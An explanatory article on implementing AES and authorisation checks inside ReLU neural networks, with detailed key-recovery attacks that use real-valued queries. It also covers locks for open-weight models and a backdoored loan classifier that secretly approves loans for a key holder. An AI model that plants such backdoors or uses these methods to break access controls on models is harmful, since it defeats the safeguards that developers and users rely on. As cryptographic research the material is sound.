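# Cryptography inside neural networks: decryption, authorisation checks and the attacks on them

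## What a cipher or a lock inside a neural network is for

A neural network can contain a cipher. The designer sets the first layers to decrypt the input, stores the secret key among the network's parameters, and feeds the result into the layers that do the ordinary work, such as those of a language model. When a user sends an encrypted request, the first layers decrypt it, a few more layers check that the sender is authorised, and the model answers only if the check succeeds. All these layers belong to one network in one file, so no separate program does the decrypting or checking.

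Decryption inside a neural network already works. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026) builds the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher behind much of the world's secure web traffic, out of artificial neurons. In the timings published with its code, the neural cipher took 11.1 milliseconds to process 10,000 blocks of 128 bits, about 2% of the 539 milliseconds that GPT-2 Large, a language model that is small by today's standards, took for its own run. The percentage varies considerably with the workload. On 2,048 tokens (word fragments, here about 512 blocks' worth), the cipher took 6.18 milliseconds and GPT-2 Large took 30.1, so the cipher added about a fifth. Llama 3.1 8B, a model some ten times larger, took 1.79 seconds, so the same 6.18 milliseconds added less than 1%. The added running time is therefore a weak argument against putting a cipher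 in front of a large model. It is harder to establish whether the cipher is secure there and whether anyone needs it.

### Layers, weights and ReLU

A neural network is a calculation done in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the layer's inputs by fixed coefficients, called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. In the networks most relevant here, that function is the ReLU, max(x, 0), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

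A neuron with two inputs, both weights equal to 1 and the constant equal to −1, computes ReLU(x + y − 1). If x and y are bits, the output is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, which is logical AND. The expression 1 − x gives NOT. Any calculation on bits can be built from ANDs and NOTs, so a large enough ReLU network can compute any digital function, including a cipher.

Weights usually come from training, in which a program adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. This does not work for AES. Shamir, one of the co-authors, reports in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, the slides of a talk on the same work, that researchers have repeatedly tried to train networks on pairs of unencrypted and encrypted blocks and have always failed. The networks memorised the pairs but could not extend them to new inputs, because a good cipher destroys the simple patterns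 that training picks up. Anyone who wants a real cipher in a network therefore has to design the weights. The alternative is a trained lock, which is made by training or editing the weights. It has no reduction to a standard cryptographic assumption, meaning no proof that breaking it would require solving a problem that cryptographers have good reason to think is hard.

### Ciphers, tags and signatures

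A block cipher scrambles a fixed-length block of bits using a secret key. Anyone with the key can reverse the scrambling, and to everyone else the result looks random. AES-128, which most of the neural work uses, turns 128 bits into 128 other bits using a 128-bit key.

Encryption alone does not show who sent a message, since any 128 bits decrypt to something, so checking that a request is authorised takes other tools. A hash function condenses a message of any length into a short fixed-length string, without a key, and is designed so that nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same string. A message authentication code is a short tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver, who has the same key, recomputes the tag and compares the two. A digital signature uses a private key for signing and a public key for verification. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors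 in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition as three algorithms: one generates the two keys, one uses the private key to sign a message, and one uses the public key to accept or reject a message with its signature. The scheme is secure if any efficient attacker has only a negligible probability of producing a valid signature for a new message, even if they can ask for signatures on messages of their choice.

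A network that checks an authentication code must contain the secret key, and anyone who extracts that key can forge requests. A signature avoids this because the network needs only the public key to check it, and the public key can't be used to forge them.

All of these tools are defined on bits. AES is undefined for an input bit of 0.3, and an ordinary computer can't supply one. A ReLU network, however, accepts 0.3 as an input. Given 0.7 and 0.8, the AND neuron above outputs 0.5, which means nothing in the logic it is supposed to implement. The network can't avoid this by rounding its inputs first, because rounding requires a jump from 0 to 1 and a ReLU network computes a continuous function. Whatever rounding layers the designer adds, some inputs will still produce values between 0 and 1.

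This mismatch exists even though neural networks run on digital hardware. When Schneier (2025) posted an early abstract of the work in *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems*, a reader, Clive Robinson, objected that today's networks run on digital logic gates, so their "real numbers" are only a finite set of discrete values. He is right about the hardware, but the cipher is still vulnerable. The common 32-bit number format has about a billion values between 0 and 1, so an input can easily be something other than a bit, and Gerault and colleagues' code recovers keys on this kind of hardware.

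### Three things the key can do

A neural network can decrypt its input, recovering the original bits from the encrypted ones for the rest of the network to work on. It can also check authorisation by computing a yes or no from the request and the tag or signature that comes with it, and using the result to let the answer through or suppress it.

The remaining function is to change the network's behaviour for the holder of a key. The published abstract by Gerault and colleagues describes this as a secret backdoor that alters the network's normal operation, while the early version on Schneier's blog had a hidden watermark in the output instead. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the hostile use with a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier passes every accuracy test the bank runs, but the firm has kept a backdoor key that lets it get a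 loan approved by altering the least significant digits of the amount requested. The firm could then sell this as a service. A developer can also use this function legitimately to make a model do more for some users than for others, if it tells everyone so.

### Secure against whom

Nobody can judge whether a cipher or lock inside a neural network is secure without first specifying what the attacker can do. People who disagree about neural ciphers are often assuming different attackers.

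Suppose first that an attacker has query access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs, and that they send only binary queries, in which every coordinate is exactly 0 or 1. A natural implementation of AES is a network that computes the cipher correctly on bits but has no protection against other inputs. On binary queries its outputs are the same as AES's, so the attacker learns nothing more than they would by querying AES itself.

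With real-valued queries, the attacker can send 0.3 or −7 where the cipher expects a bit, or change one coordinate slightly and see whether the output changes. Gerault and colleagues used such queries to recover randomly chosen AES-128 keys in every trial, from a network that gave correct answers on all binary inputs. Kim (2026), in *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, calls this a gap between "Boolean security" and "geometric security". Gerault and colleagues also designed protective layers around the cipher and proved that, with them, real-valued queries reveal no more than binary ones. The proof assumes exact real numbers, and Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, showed that it does not carry over to the rounded numbers computers use. With 128 chosen queries, they recovered the first round key of protected AES-128, which determines the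 whole key in that version of AES. A claim of security against real-valued queries therefore needs to specify the arithmetic used.

An attacker with weight access has the model file and can read it, change it and retrain it. The guarantee of Gerault and colleagues does not cover this case, because it assumes that nobody outside can see or alter the key. If the key is a set of weights, anyone who has the file can read it. Weight access also affects whether a backdoor can be detected. The signature-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues is provably undetectable to anyone who can only query the model, but they concede that someone who inspects the model may be able to detect it. To hide a backdoor from someone who has every weight, they needed different constructions, which apply to narrower families of networks.

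What counts as a successful attack varies too. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) studies attackers who try to work out a model's weights from a device's power consumption. It notes that an attack on a cipher has to recover the exact secret, whereas an approximate copy is often good enough for someone stealing a model.

In a second set of slides with the same title, Shamir claims that the protective transformation, as a side benefit, also protects weights that don't hold key bits. He argues that general methods for extracting weights through queries cannot distinguish these from the weights that do, so a technique that protects the key bits protects every weight in the network. This seems right for exact extraction through real-valued queries. But the transformation does little against a competitor who trains an imitation on the model's ordinary answers, because that doesn't require the exact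 weights.

### Why put it inside the network

Shamir gives both theoretical and practical reasons for putting cryptography inside neural networks. The theoretical reason is that neural networks are a major new model of computation, and cryptographers like to ask what happens to their tools in a new model. The first practical reason is that chips built only to run neural networks may become widespread, in particular photonic chips, which compute with light. If a request goes straight into such a chip without passing through an ordinary processor, any decryption has to be implemented in neurons.

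That hardware is arriving, but mostly alongside an ordinary processor. In November 2026, Q.ANT showed a photonic processor running a language model together with a conventional AMD graphics chip, and Peddie (2026), in *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light*, puts the commercial systems in the second half of 2027. The photonic processor in Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) sits on a card that plugs into a standard computer, and the company presents it as a look ahead. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *New optical chip can help advance generative AI* (2025) describes LightGen as an all-optical chip that can run large generative models, which is closer to what the argument needs. Even so, a request arriving over the internet has already passed through digital electronics that could decrypt it. The hardware argument is strongest for an owner who trusts the chip but not the computer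 around it, and who wants the readable text to exist only inside the chip.

Shamir's next reason is training on encrypted data in federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together without sharing their raw data. This case looks weaker, because every participant usually holds a copy of the model and could read a decryption key out of its weights. If the first layers decrypt the data, whoever runs the network can also read it in the later layers. Fully homomorphic encryption avoids that problem because it allows computation on data that stays encrypted throughout. A neural cipher would help only if a protected chip held the key and did the training, so the case again depends on hardware.

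Developers who publish their models have a different reason to use a lock. They may want to give vetted researchers a capability, such as advanced virology, that the public should not have. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the present practice as separate deployments, in which the public gets a model with the sensitive capability removed or suppressed and privileged users reach another model through a closed service. This limits what developers can release openly, prevents organisations with confidential data from running the fuller model on their own machines, and requires maintaining several versions. A single released file that served several classes of user, each with its own key, would avoid these problems.

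### When ordinary software is enough

A short program in front of the model could also do most of what the opening example does. It would decrypt each request, check the signature and pass on only valid requests. This is the better design if the operator runs the model on its own servers and attackers can reach it only by sending requests. The software is mature, and Intel processors have built-in instructions for AES. The program can also reject every input that is not a bit, which a ReLU network cannot do. Shamir calls it an "unreasonable restriction" to assume that attackers of an analog machine will send it only digital inputs, but the program enforces that restriction.

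The lack of a conventional processor does not justify a cipher made of ReLU neurons either, if the AI chip can handle bits. *Repurposing Neural Networks for Efficient Cryptographic Computation* (Jin, Ma and Lin, 2025) translated AES into a model for TensorFlow, Google's framework for neural networks, using the table lookups and bitwise operations that the major frameworks already support. The model ran on Nvidia graphics chips and on Google's own AI chips, and encrypted up to 4.09 times faster than earlier AES programs written by hand for graphics chips. It is a neural network in the sense that the framework treats it as one, but its layers work on integers, so the problem of fractional inputs such as 0.3 does not arise. A cipher made of ReLU neurons is justified only on a chip that can compute only weighted sums and ReLUs, or where the owner cannot trust the digital step before the network.

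Guard software that runs in front of the network also fails when attackers run the model themselves, because anyone who has downloaded the file can delete the guard. Moving the guard inside the file does not help by itself, since the same person can cut off the layers that decrypt or check and start the calculation at the next layer. It helps only if the rest of the network does not work properly without the key and the key is not in the file. El Feghali and colleagues aim for this with their tiered language models, in which the key is a list of instructions for rearranging about 5% of the weights, and only authorised users receive it.

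## How AES is built out of neurons

Nobody has managed to train a network to compute AES, more because of AES itself than because of the training methods. A good cipher must prevent someone who has seen many pairs of plaintext (the unencrypted block) and ciphertext (the encrypted one) from predicting the ciphertext of a new plaintext. A network trained on such pairs would have to make the same prediction, so training one successfully would break AES.

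Training fails even on some ciphers weaker than AES. *Neural Cryptanalysis* (2019) measured how many ciphertext bits simple networks could predict correctly after training. A network that has learned nothing gets about 50% right by chance. The networks learned to imitate Hitag2, a cipher used in car keys, but could handle only ciphers weaker than three rounds of DES. The full version of DES, the predecessor of AES, has sixteen rounds. *A Machine Learning-Based Framework for Assessing Cryptographic Indistinguishability of Lightweight Block Ciphers* (2024) reports an easier test, in which models only had to recognise which of two messages had been encrypted with Speck or Simon, two small ciphers designed for cheap devices. After training on a limited number of distinct ciphertexts, the models classified those ciphertexts correctly but were right only about 50% of the time on new ones.

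Training works on a piece of AES small enough to memorise. *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications* (2019) trained networks to combine one byte with a fixed key byte and look the result up in the S-box, the fixed AES table that replaces each 8-bit value with another. It kept only networks that got every training example right. A byte has only 256 possible values, so the training set can contain them all and the network never has to generalise. The whole cipher has 2^128 possible inputs (about 3.4 × 10^38), which is too many to list. The way to get AES into a network is therefore to split it into pieces with few input bits, write out the full table for each piece, and turn the tables into weights by hand.

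### Corner functions

The possible inputs to a piece with n bits are the corners of an n-dimensional cube. With three bits this is an ordinary cube with eight corners, from 000 to 111. The basic tool that Shamir describes is the corner function, a single ReLU neuron that outputs 1 at one chosen corner and 0 at all the others. To make one, add the inputs that should be 1, subtract the inputs that should be 0, subtract the number of ones less one, and apply ReLU. For a corner with m ones, this is

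ReLU( (sum of the inputs that should be 1) − (sum of the inputs that should be 0) − (m − 1) ).

At the chosen corner, the first sum is m and the second is 0, so the neuron outputs ReLU(1) = 1. Each wrong bit lowers the total by 1, because either a 1 is missing from the first sum or an extra 1 appears in the second. An input with d wrong bits therefore gives ReLU(1 − d), which is 0 if any bit is wrong.

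The corner 101 has two ones, so its corner function is ReLU(x1 − x2 + x3 − 1). On the eight corners it gives:

| Input x1x2x3 | Bits that differ from 101 | x1 − x2 + x3 − 1 | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 011 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The AND neuron ReLU(x + y − 1) is the corner function for 11.

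Corner functions can represent any table with a one-bit output. The designer makes one neuron for each input where the output should be 1 and adds up their outputs. On a binary input at most one of these neurons outputs 1, so the sum is also a bit. But the number of neurons grows quickly, because each extra input bit doubles the number of corners. Under a fixed key, each output bit of AES is 1 for exactly half of all plaintexts, so treating the whole cipher as one table would take 2^127 neurons per output bit. The designer therefore has to divide the cipher into small pieces.

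### XOR and the S-box

AES mixes in its key with XOR, which outputs 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they are equal. Its table has two ones, at the corners 10 and 01, so it takes two neurons:

XOR(x, k) = ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x).

Both neurons output 0 when the bits x and k are equal, and one outputs 1 when they differ. For real-valued inputs, the two outputs sum to |x − k|.

Shamir calls these neurons back-to-back because both start to rise from the same line, x = k. A variant separates the two ReLUs, leaving a flat strip between them. For example, 2·ReLU(x − k − ½) + 2·ReLU(k − x − ½) gives the same four answers on bits, but its output stays at 0 while x and k are less than ½ apart.

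The S-box has eight input bits and eight output bits. Each output bit has its own 256-row table, and the output is 1 in exactly 128 rows. The designer builds each output bit by adding up 128 corner functions in one hidden layer (a layer between a network's input and its output). The whole S-box needs eight such groups, or 1,024 neurons, all in the same hidden layer.

For example, the S-box replaces 01010011 with 11101101. The corner function for this input is

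ReLU(x2 + x4 + x7 + x8 − x1 − x3 − x5 − x6 − 3),

and a copy of it sits in six of the eight groups, one for each 1 in the output. When 01010011 arrives, those six copies output 1 and the other 1,018 neurons output 0, so the eight sums spell 11101101.

A designer could avoid the copies by making each corner function once and sending its output to every group that needs it. This would take 255 neurons, one for each possible byte except 01010010, which needs no neuron because the S-box replaces it with all zeros.

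### A full round

AES has been a US federal standard since the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001). The cipher works on a state of 16 bytes. AES-128 first combines the state with a round key, which is key material derived from the main key, and then runs ten rounds. Jin and colleagues set out the steps of a round, which translate into neurons as follows:

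1. **Substitution.** Each of the 16 bytes goes through the S-box. This takes 16 copies of the S-box network side by side, or 16,384 neurons.
2. **Shifting rows.** The 16 bytes change places. This costs no neurons, because the designer only has to connect each output to a different input of the next layer.
3. **Mixing columns.** The bytes combine in groups of four. The new first byte of a group is the XOR of twice the first byte, three times the second, and the third and fourth unchanged, and the other three follow the same pattern. "Twice" and "three times" refer to a special arithmetic in which the result always fits in a byte, so each multiplication is another table from 8 bits to 8 bits.
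4. **Adding the round key.** The state is combined bit by bit with the next round key, which takes 128 XORs, or 256 neurons.

The last round leaves out the column mixing. AES consists entirely of tables from 8 bits to 8 bits and XORs of two bits, both of which are sums of corner functions. Shamir calls the resulting network the natural implementation of AES.

If a designer followed this recipe literally, a full round would take about 50,000 neurons, and the whole cipher would take a little under half a million, in 48 layers. Multiplying by 2 and 3 would use about two thirds of the neurons in a full round. This is wasteful, because multiplying a byte by 2 in this arithmetic takes only three XORs and some rewiring, so six neurons can replace 1,024.

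*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) points out that block ciphers and ReLU networks both alternate linear layers with one kind of nonlinear step, the S-box in ciphers and the ReLU in networks. However, the linear layers of AES don't become linear layers of the network. AES's mixing step is linear in XOR arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0, but a neural network uses ordinary addition, where 1 + 1 = 2. Every XOR therefore needs its own ReLUs, including those in AES's linear layers.

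The same method works for any digital circuit, since AND, OR and NOT suffice to build one. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) gives ReLU formulas for AND and OR with any number of inputs. If s is the sum of r input bits, then OR is ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), and AND is ReLU(s − r + 1) − ReLU(s − r). The paper's XOR of r bits needs r neurons in its hidden layer, whereas corner functions would need 2^(r−1). The paper uses these formulas to convert logic circuits that a program has learned from examples into networks, and proves that the network and the circuit agree on every binary input. A hash function or a signature check can be built into a network in the same way, though it may need many more gates.

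### How fast it runs

The code that Gerault, Shamir and colleagues published contains a basic version of neural AES and a table-based one. The table-based version uses T-tables, a standard trick from fast AES software. A T-table merges the S-box with the multiplications that follow it into one larger table, from 8 bits to 32, so that only XORs remain. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, which runs the Eurocrypt conference, awarded the code its ["Results Reproduced"] badge, as the paper's official record shows. The published benchmark gives these times:

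| Version | 1 block | 10,000 blocks | Throughput at 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, encryption | 0.446 ms | 4.11 ms | 311.5 Mbit/s |
| Basic, decryption | 0.485 ms | 5.42 ms | 236.4 Mbit/s |
| Table-based, encryption | 0.354 ms | 3.47 ms | 368.7 Mbit/s |

In the basic version, encrypting 10,000 blocks takes only about nine times as long as encrypting one, because the hardware processes many blocks in parallel. At that batch size, the network encrypts 2.4 million blocks per second. That is enough for about nine Zoom meetings of 50 people, each of which Jin and colleagues put at 262,144 blocks per second.

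A model that receives encrypted requests has to decrypt them, which is about a quarter slower than encrypting, probably because undoing the column mixing takes multiplications by four different constants instead of two. The benchmark has no decryption figure for the table-based version. A designer can avoid the slowdown by using AES in counter mode, the mode Jin and colleagues mainly tested. In counter mode, both sides encrypt a running counter and XOR the result with the message, so the receiver also needs only AES encryption.

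Gerault and colleagues do not name the hardware in the code's documentation, so these figures are hard to compare with those for other AES programs. The figures also don't fit well with the comparison with GPT-2 Large, where 10,000 blocks took 11.1 milliseconds, about three times the 3.47 milliseconds in the table. That run used the table-based version with its protective layers, but those layers add only 0.3% at this batch size, so the two benchmarks probably ran under different conditions. The throughput figures are only a guide to the order of magnitude, a few hundred megabits per second.

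### Where the key sits

In one set of slides, Shamir feeds the key into the network as extra inputs that the attacker can neither see nor change. In later slides, Shamir makes the key a set of internal weights.

The neuron ReLU(x − k) can receive k as an input, with a weight of −1, or the designer can write −k into the neuron as its constant. Either way the pair of neurons computes |x − k|, so an attacker who can only query the network cannot tell which design it uses. In the published code, the designer supplies the key as an integer when creating the network, and the finished network takes only the plaintext, as 128 numbers per block.

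If the key is an input, one network file can serve many keys, but ordinary software or extra layers must derive the round keys each time. If the key is fixed, the designer can compute all eleven AES-128 round keys in advance and store them as 1,408 constants, but changing the key then means changing the file.

### What the network computes on bits and between them

A neural implementation of a cipher is correct if, for every binary input, it outputs exactly the bits that the cipher would. Nobody can test all 2^128 inputs, but a designer can test each component on all of its own inputs, four for an XOR and 256 for an S-box. Each component then outputs the right bits, which are valid inputs for the next, so the whole network is correct. Rounding errors can't build up, because on binary inputs the sum inside each S-box neuron is a whole number between −7 and 1, which the usual computer number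 formats store exactly. Official test vectors, which Jin and colleagues used to check their own version of AES, can then catch mistakes such as a wrong table entry.

Correctness only constrains the network's output on binary inputs, but the network also returns an output for every other input. Kim describes the natural implementation as a continuous, piecewise-linear function of 128 real numbers that happens to match AES at the corners of the cube, and Shamir says it computes "something weird otherwise".

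Suppose the S-box network's input is 0101001t, where t is a number between 0 and 1. The only corners close enough to affect the output are 01010010, which the S-box replaces with all zeros, and 01010011, which it replaces with 11101101. The network therefore outputs t times 11101101. At t = 0.3, that is 0.3 in six positions and 0 in the other two. If instead two of the eight inputs are 0.5 and the rest are bits, no corner is close enough, so all 1,024 neurons output 0 and the network returns eight zeros whatever the table contains.

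Inputs outside the range from 0 to 1 have a larger effect. If an attacker sends −7 in place of a plaintext bit, the XOR outputs 7 when the key bit is 0 and 8 when it is 1. A 7 at one input of the S-box outweighs up to six wrong bits at the others, so dozens of corner functions in each group are active at once. Each output "bit" is then a number in the low hundreds, which passes to the next step of the round.

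Two correct networks can also differ on inputs that are not bits. The back-to-back and separated versions of XOR agree on bits, but with k = 0 and x = 0.3 one outputs 0.3 and the other outputs 0. Ghoukasian and Kratsios's AND has a second neuron that always outputs 0 on bits and only stops the result from rising above 1 on larger inputs. They assign no logical meaning to what their networks output when the inputs are not bits. This is harmless in an ordinary logic circuit, but in a cipher those outputs depend on the key, and an attacker who can send such inputs can use the outputs to recover the key.

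## Recovering the key with inputs that are not bits

An attacker can learn far more from real-valued queries than from binary ones, even about a single neuron. Suppose the attacker can query a corner function of n bits but doesn't know which corner it marks. With binary queries, each wrong guess returns 0 and rules out only one corner, so the search takes on the order of 2^n queries.

Shamir shows that n real-valued queries are enough. The attacker starts at the centre of the cube, where every coordinate is 0.5, and in each query raises a different coordinate by n. The output is positive if that bit of the corner is 1, and 0 if the bit is 0. For the corner 101, whose function is ReLU(x1 − x2 + x3 − 1), the three queries give:

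| Query | x1 − x2 + x3 − 1 | Output | Bit of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| (0.5, 3.5, 0.5) | −3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 3.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

This works for every corner. At the centre, each coordinate differs from the corner's by 1/2, so the sum inside the neuron is 1 − n/2 for any corner. Raising one coordinate by n changes the sum to 1 + n/2, which is always positive, if the corner has a 1 there, and to 1 − 3n/2, which is always negative, if it has a 0.

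For a 128-bit key, the attacker needs 128 queries instead of about 2^128. Grover's algorithm, the standard quantum search method, would still need about 2^64. In his later slides, Shamir says the gap doesn't depend on high-precision numbers, and the queries above use only two values, 0.5 and n + 0.5.

The gap depends on the attacker being able to send large numbers, because one large coordinate outweighs all the wrong bits elsewhere. If every input has to stay between 0 and 1, this shortcut no longer works. A corner function then responds only when the input's distances from the corner, added up over all coordinates, come to less than 1. No point in the cube is that close to more than two corners, because corners that differ in two or more bits are at least 2 apart. Each query can therefore test at most two corners, and the search again takes about 2^(n−1) queries.

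Clipping the inputs isn't enough to protect a neural implementation of AES, because an attacker can attack the key one byte at a time, and a byte has only 256 possible values.

### Moving one bit around zero

AES starts by XORing each plaintext bit x with a key bit k. The attacker chooses x and knows how the network is built, so k is the only unknown. In the back-to-back version, the XOR neurons compute |x − k|.

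The attacker picks any binary plaintext in which x is 0 and sends it twice, once with x changed to −0.1 and once with it changed to 0.1. If k is 0, the XOR outputs 0.1 both times. Every later layer receives the same numbers, so the two ciphertexts are identical. If k is 1, the XOR outputs 1.1 and then 0.9, and the difference spreads through the remaining rounds to the ciphertext. The ciphertexts are meaningless lists of real numbers, but the attacker only has to check whether they are equal. Repeating this for each of the 128 bits gives the first round key, which in AES-128 is the main key itself.

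A reader of Schneier's blog who signs as Lozenge explained why this works. A continuous function that computes XOR on bits must have a bend, and the bend's position along x depends on k, so finding the bend reveals k.

The separated version of XOR, which has a flat strip between its two ReLUs, is easier to attack. When k is 0, a small change to x stays inside the strip and has no effect on the output, but when k is 1, the output changes. The table gives the XOR's output for each design, first for x = −0.1 and then for x = 0.1.

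| XOR design | Outputs if k = 0 | Outputs if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Back-to-back | 0.1 and 0.1 | 1.1 and 0.9 |
| Separated | 0 and 0 | 1.2 and 0.8 |
| Sigmoid | 0.011 and 0.011 | 1.18 and 0.83 |
| Back-to-back, inputs clipped to [0, 1] | 0 and 0.1 | 1 and 0.9 |
| Separated, inputs clipped to [0, 1] | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0.8 |

The sigmoid row covers networks that use a smooth function, sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), in place of the ReLU. Shamir builds the XOR for such a network as

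c1 · (sigmoid(x − k + 1) + sigmoid(k − x + 1)) − c2,

with the constants chosen so that the answers on bits are right. Solving for them gives c1 ≈ −12.30 and c2 ≈ −17.98. Swapping x and k only swaps the two sigmoids, so the output depends only on the distance between x and k, as it does with |x − k|. Moving x by the same amount in either direction from 0 therefore gives equal outputs when k is 0 and unequal ones when k is 1. The smooth curve has no sharp bend, but the attack needs only the symmetry. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, reach a similar conclusion about ordinary networks: smooth functions don't effectively protect the weights against an attacker who can only send queries.

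### When the network clips its inputs

A designer can clip each input with two extra neurons, using ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). This turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1, and leaves values in between unchanged. Clipping stops the attack on the back-to-back XOR because the query x = −0.1 now reaches the cipher as 0, so the attacker is comparing 0 with 0.1. As the table shows, the XOR's two outputs then differ for both values of k. Clipping does not protect the separated XOR, where comparing 0 with 0.1 is enough to find the key bit.

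Shamir attacks the clipped back-to-back version using the S-box right after the XOR. An output bit of 1 comes from one active corner function, whose value falls as the input moves away from the corner. When an output bit is 0, no corner function is active, so a small enough change to the input has no effect. The whole S-box output is therefore unaffected by small enough changes only when all eight bits are 0, which happens for exactly one input, 01010010.

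Moving only the last bit of 01010010 changes the output, as in the earlier example. The simplest way for the attacker to avoid this is to move all eight bits towards the middle by the same small amount. Every neighbouring corner then stays more than a distance of 1 away, and its neuron outputs 0.

Suppose the key byte, unknown to the attacker, is 00101011. The attacker tries all 256 values of the matching plaintext byte and sends two queries for each. One uses exact bits, and the other replaces every 0 in that byte with 0.01 and every 1 with 0.99.

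- **Plaintext byte 01111000.** XOR with the key byte gives 01010011, which the S-box replaces with 11101101. In the second query each input to the S-box is 0.01 away from its bit, so the total distance from the corner is 0.08. The six ones in the output drop from 1 to 0.92, and the ciphertext changes.
- **Plaintext byte 01111001.** XOR with the key byte gives 01010010, so the S-box outputs eight zeros. In the second query, the distance to each neighbouring corner is 0.99 + 7 × 0.01 = 1.06, so no neuron responds. The S-box again outputs eight zeros, and the two ciphertexts are identical.

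Once the attacker finds the plaintext byte that gives identical ciphertexts, they compute 01111001 XOR 01010010 = 00101011, which is the key byte. Repeating this for all 16 bytes gives the whole round key.

A wrong guess is very unlikely to produce a match. It changes the S-box output, and column mixing spreads that change over four bytes. The next round would absorb the change only if all four bytes were 01010010 when they reached their S-boxes, which happens about once in four billion tries.

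The same attack works on a network that decrypts, with one different constant. AES decryption XORs the ciphertext with the last round key and then applies the inverse S-box. The inverse S-box gives all zeros for the input 01100011, so the attacker looks for that value. This recovers the last round key instead of the first, but in AES-128 any round key is enough to work out the others. In counter mode, the message enters only at the final XOR, after the AES computation. Real-valued queries can therefore reach the key only if the user also supplies the counter's starting value, which is usually sent with the message.

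### How many queries the attacks take

In the first abstract of the work, posted on the news page of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025), Gerault and colleagues report recovering all of 1,000 randomly chosen AES-128 keys. Shamir also reports a 100% success rate for the attack on the clipped version. We would expect this from the argument, because neither attack relies on statistics or on luck with the key.

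In the sample runs that Gerault, Shamir and colleagues published with their code, the program used 512 pairs of queries against the back-to-back XOR, 512 against the separated XOR and 4,096 against the clipped network. Each run started from a single plaintext and correctly recovered all 128 bits of a random key. The program used 256 pairs per key byte against the clipped network and four per key bit against the other two, although one per bit should be enough in principle. The extra pairs are probably a cross-check, since the program counts the errors it detects separately from those it misses. Even the largest run used only 8,192 queries, which the basic neural AES could process in under four milliseconds at its benchmark speed.

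These numbers are small compared with those for other attacks that extract a network's secrets through queries. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* notes that the existing fast methods for extracting weights need high-precision models, typically with 64-bit numbers, and work only on fairly small or simple networks. The attacker of a neural cipher already knows the whole network except the key. Each unknown is a single bit, and a step as large as 0.1 is enough to reveal it.

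To attack a neural cipher, the attacker also has to see enough of the output to test whether two outputs are equal. Many early attacks on ordinary networks need more than this. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* points out that they assume access to the exact numbers that the last layer produces. If the cipher sits in front of a language model, the attacker sees only the model's answer. Identical decrypted inputs still give identical answers as long as the model doesn't choose its words at random. If it does choose them at random, the attacker has to repeat each query and compare how often different answers appear. Two different decrypted inputs can also produce the same answer, so the attacker may have to try several starting messages.

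A network that returns only "accepted" or "refused" reveals much less. Almost every test query decrypts to nonsense, so the network refuses both queries in a pair whatever the key bit is. With the separated XOR, however, an attacker who has recorded one valid request can still recover the key. Changing a 0 in that request to 0.1 leaves the decrypted message unchanged if the key bit is 0 and corrupts it if the key bit is 1. Lowering a 1 to 0.9 tests the key bit in the same way, so about 128 queries would be enough.

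### The second half of an AES-256 key

AES-192 and AES-256 also start by XORing the state with a 128-bit round key, so the attacks above work on their first round key too. But that round key is only the first 128 bits of a longer main key. With AES-192, 64 bits remain unknown, and an attacker with a very large amount of computing power could try every possibility. With AES-256, 128 bits remain, and searching them is as infeasible as searching for a whole AES-128 key. Those 128 bits are the second round key, so an attacker who recovers the first two round keys has the whole AES-256 key.

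Kim and Lee took this step in September 2026. Assuming the same kind of access as Gerault and colleagues, they recover the second round key of unprotected AES-256 in about 2^39 (550 billion) queries. Their attack combines the S-box's ability to absorb small changes with a collision test, which looks for different plaintexts that give the same output.

The large number of queries probably comes from column mixing. A small change to one plaintext byte reaches four bytes before the second round of S-boxes, and all four must equal 01010010 for the change to vanish. Only one of the 2^32 possible four-byte values meets that condition. 2^39 queries would take about two and a half days at the speed of the basic neural AES, and more than 17 years through an online service that answered a thousand queries per second.

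Kwangjo Kim, who is not the Kim of Kim and Lee, had already reported an attack in April 2026 that needs far fewer queries. Kwangjo Kim claims to have recovered the whole main key of AES-128, AES-192 and AES-256 for 1,000 random keys of each size, using a number of queries proportional to 128 times the number of rounds. AES-256 has 14 rounds, so this suggests something like 1,800 queries, about 300 million times fewer than Kim and Lee need. But Kim and Lee write that the known attacks on the unprotected network reach only the first round key.

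For AES-128 the two accounts agree, because the first round key is the main key. For longer keys, both can be right only if they are about different kinds of access or different networks.

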